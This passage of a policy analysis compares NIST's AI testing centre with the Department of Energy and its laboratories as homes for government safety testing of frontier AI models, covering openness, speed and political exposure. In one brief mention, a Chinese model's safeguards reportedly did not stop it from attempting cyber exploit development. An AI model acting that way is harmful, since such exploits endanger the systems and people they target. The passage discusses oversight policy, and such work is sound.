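Before the White House tightened its control in June 2026, NIST was much more open than DOE. In late 2024, NIST's AI institute and its British counterpart jointly published methods and scores from their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST later published detailed reports on Chinese models. DOE has published nothing comparable for a frontier model. Its laboratories have published the small Los Alamos trial and descriptions of Livermore's platforms, while the figures for the nuclear classifier came from Anthropic.

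NIST's lead is now smaller, although some results still came out after the reported halt. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after news of the halt. In July the NIST centre and Britain's AI Security Institute tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They found that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development", according to an August letter in which Khanna (2026), a California congressman, complained that the centre's results were no longer public. It isn't clear which of the two released that finding.

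Publication lets outsiders catch mistakes. Readers could not check Los Alamos's confident first announcement about its trial with beginners until the full paper appeared. If the paper had stayed secret, Congress and the public would have had only the announcement.

A tester can publish useful results without helping criminals. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models with public weights were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this finding to estimate how long they have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes freely available, and it gives attackers no instructions. The institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and publishing results like these makes that conflict of interest easier to accept.

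DOE could publish more without revealing Restricted Data, for example on how well a model defends a simulated power station. Its science laboratories are accustomed to open research, but a weapons laboratory would have to become less secretive. Its staff can lose their clearances or go to prison for revealing too much, and they face no penalty for withholding information that could safely be published.

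Secrecy also limits work with other countries. When two institutes run the same test and get different scores, they can compare prompts and find out why, but not if the questions are stored on an American classified network. DOE could share some nuclear questions with Britain, but not with most members of the international network that NIST's centre belongs to. This limit is unavoidable for nuclear tests, but moving tests of deception or ordinary hacking to a weapons laboratory would create a new obstacle.

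### Speed

NIST already has testing agreements with AI companies, which gives it a head start on contracts. DOE's Genesis agreements with the same companies cover scientific research, so DOE probably couldn't use them to demand an unreleased model without safeguards. NIST's first two testing agreements took most of a year, though DOE could copy the terms and finish sooner.

DOE is better placed than NIST to start work once it has a model. It can assign a task to a laboratory under its existing contract with the laboratory's operator, without holding a competition. NIST usually has to open its contracts and grants to competition, and members of Congress criticised it in 2023 for apparently planning not to do so.

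The laboratories can also offer higher salaries than most federal agencies. NIST partly makes up for this by taking guest researchers and working with non-profits. *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published by NIST, lists both options alongside ordinary federal jobs. NIST's San Francisco office also helps it recruit, because many of the people it wants live nearby and might not move to New Mexico.

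DOE has an advantage in classified tests because thousands of laboratory employees already have clearances, but few of them are experts in language models. If Los Alamos hires a machine-learning engineer from a company, the engineer may wait many months for a Q clearance, just as a NIST employee would. Neither would have to wait to work on unclassified tests.

The best measure of speed would be how long each agency takes to test a new model, but there are only a few examples. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in late July, and the American and British institutes tested it before the end of the month. Transformer reports that the NIST centre also seems to have tested an American model a few days before it went offline. NNSA's pilot with Anthropic took ten months for two models, and Los Alamos needed about seven months to get an OpenAI model running on its Venado supercomputer.

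DOE may not always be slower. The pilot was the first test of its kind and involved classified computers, while a quick test of a chatbot's safeguards needs neither new equipment nor clearances. DOE can also move quickly when the president cares about a project. It invited proposals for Genesis in March 2026, received more than 5,000 in six weeks and announced the first winners in July. Oak Ridge had the Lux supercomputer running in less than a year. No one has published the outcome of requiring DOE to test a model in 30 days, so its speed at this job remains unknown.

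### Political exposure

In 2026 the NIST centre lost two directors in about three months, stopped publishing most of its results and began to answer informally to the White House. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported in July that Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but they still hadn't done so in November. Fall knew the laboratories well because he had run DOE's Office of Science during Trump's first term, but his experience didn't keep him in the job or keep the centre independent. A Commerce official said that everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary.

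The history of DOE's own AI offices suggests that a bigger department with a cabinet secretary would not have protected the centre. In December 2023 the Biden administration closed DOE's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office and divided its work between the Office of Science and the chief information officer, according to FedScoop's *Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office's work transferred to other agency subgroups*. The office that Executive Order 14110 required opened the same month and lasted until the reorganisation of November 2025. DOE didn't answer questions about what several of the new offices would do, according to FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices*.

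The old office's name has also reappeared with a different purpose. The Department of Energy's undated page *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* describes plans for a "Scientific Superintelligence Lab" that would build models, share data with leading AI companies and write papers with them. It doesn't mention testing those companies' models for danger. The contact address on the page is "The Office of Placeholder", so the office may never have properly started work.

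The laboratories are also subject to political control. In December 2025 DOE renamed the National Renewable Energy Laboratory the National Laboratory of the Rockies, removing a phrase the administration disliked. A president can't dismiss a contractor's employees directly, but DOE approves laboratory directors and decides what work the laboratories get.

NNSA's testing of AI for nuclear risks has survived better. The agency exists by law, both parties support its main work, and the nuclear part of Biden's testing instructions seems to have continued under Trump. An AI Safety Institute inside NNSA might therefore have kept its nuclear experts through the change of president. It's much less clear that the institute could have kept a programme on deception or loss of control, since that work has weaker ties to nuclear weapons and a new administration could easily have called it a distraction.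 Even NNSA's core staff faced cuts in February 2025, when DOE dismissed several hundred of them, then reversed most of the dismissals within days.

Placing the testers in DOE might not have given them more influence. Transformer attributes the decision about the American model that went offline to a struggle among people close to the president, and says the NIST centre's tests seem to have had little effect on it. It names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and, to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, among others, but not the Energy Secretary.
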